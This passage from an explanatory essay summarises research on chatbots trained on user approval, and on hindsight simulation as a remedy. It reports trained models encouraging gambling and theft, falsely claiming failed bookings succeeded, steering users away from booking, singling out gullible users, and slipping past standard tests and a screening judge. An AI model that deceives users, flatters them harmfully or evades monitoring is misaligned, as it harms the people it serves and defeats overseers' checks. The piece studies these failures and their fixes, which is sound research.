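β log(M_agree / M_correct)

from the reward of every answer that endorses a false claim, whenever this number is positive. In the heavily trained rug example it is about 0.86, just enough to hold agreement at the original 20%. They prove that no other way of preventing the increase changes the trained model less. The difficulty is practical. Developers would need a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a false belief, including when it does so by implication, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

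### Learning whom to flatter

Quiz questions reveal little about how far a model might go to please someone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by making users' approval the only reward. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and built four settings with about 128,000 opening situations.

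| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and hopes for encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking assistant | Asks for a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky step | Wavers about trying something, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
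| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Llama 3 8B also simulated the users in three settings, and GPT-4o-mini simulated them for the risky steps. The simulated user rated each answer from 1 to 10. To imitate real thumbs ratings, which few people leave, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

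Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy chat, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing the missing stock. Similar training also increased harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

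Few real therapy clients would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Most simulated users in the new version were independent people who approved of sound advice. The rest were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged them. The model could read a short profile of each user, similar to the memory some chatbots keep. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

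The arithmetic of averages explains why. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises the chance of approval by 0.6 with a gullible user and lowers it by 0.6 with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would change average approval by

0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.6 = −0.576

so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the gullible users changes the average by 0.02 × 0.6 = +0.012. That is a tiny gain, but nothing in the reward opposes it.

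Using only the extreme ratings can give a small group more influence. If every gullible user gave top ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples (2 / 6.25 = 32%). Something similar could happen in a real product, where people with strong feelings leave most of the ratings.

In follow-up experiments where half the users were gullible, the model learned to identify them without any mention of gullibility in their profiles. It learned even faster when the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the others. When there were no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on how the conversation developed. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others, so by misjudging some users it also gave harmful advice to people who had never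 rewarded it.

### Why ordinary checks missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gullible users. The therapy model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model. The tests contain quiz questions, poems and unfinished sentences. None of these suggest that a dependent person is asking for permission to gamble, so a larger sample of the same questions wouldn't have helped.

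Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made the harmful behavior harder to detect. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful, but it scored better on the standard tests.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale, and another version used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the blatantly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them after training only on borderline ones.

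For the booking assistant, screening replaced one kind of deception with a subtler one. The judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions named hidden errors as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had gone through and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers would have discovered the original lie at the airport, but someone who decides to stay at home may never find out that the tool had failed.

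Reading the model's reasoning also didn't help much. When Williams and colleagues had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the text almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. This evidence is only suggestive, because their instructions strongly pushed the model to justify itself, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

### Simulated users and real ones

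All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It was also artificial in that the booking tool always failed and users who took a risky step always had a good experience. Users' approval was the only reward, whereas companies usually combine it with others.

Williams and colleagues accept that their settings are partly unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They add that the 2% result means only a small minority of users need to give bad feedback. They considered an experiment with real users too costly and ethically doubtful, since it would have meant repeatedly releasing models that might encourage addiction. This is a good defence of the method, but it leaves open whether a real minority would give feedback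 consistent enough for a model to learn from, among millions of other ratings given for unrelated reasons.

The thumbs ratings of Claude and the A/B test of GPT-4o provide some support for the main assumption, that people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Neither involved a model known to single out susceptible people. GPT-4o's flattery was so indiscriminate that users noticed it within a day, while targeted flattery would draw far fewer complaints. A company could look for targeted flattery by giving a model the same question with different user profiles or memories attached and comparing the answers. Paid raters pose less of a risk because the model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn what fools raters in general but can't tailor an answer to one rater's weaknesses.

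### Asking for the verdict later

Many of these failures happen because people judge advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy called hindsight simulation. A model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before judging the chatbot.

The main experiments used a shopping assistant. The user needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the user has to ask for them. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a user who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs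 $400 gets 0.8.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the users and judged the chatbot's responses, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When it judged the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction ratings, but the real value to the user fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the Llama model saw the outcome before judging, both measures rose. The same pattern appeared with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

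The researchers then tested two trained shopping assistants on 200 people, with half using each. Participants rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after buyers had learned whether it met their needs. Buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
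| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings are almost identical. A company that compared them in an A/B test using those ratings and picked the higher score would have released the assistant that misled its customers.

Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to exaggerate, because the simulated outcome does not depend on the chatbot's claims. Calling a television 8K doesn't make the simulated television sharper. Some of the honesty also carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model's average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the other model's fell to 0.43. Scores on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, differed only slightly, at 0.685 for the original model, 0.667 for the hindsight model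 and 0.700 for the other.

Shopping is an easy case because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the buyer soon finds out. Models also supplied all the training judgements, and the human participants chose from a short list of questions with prewritten replies. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A model trained this way might learn to discourage any decision that could go wrong, as the booking assistant did.

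Some companies already collect this kind of feedback from real users. GitHub measures how much suggested code programmers keep, as well as how much they accept, and online shops know which purchases customers return. For most conversations, a company would have to ask users weeks later, when few may reply, or rely on a simulation that could be wrong in the same way as the chatbot about, say, a business plan.

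Hindsight is least useful when the outcome that matters never happened. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, they may lose the friend and still think a month later that the advice was right. To rate it lower, they would have to know what an apology might have achieved.
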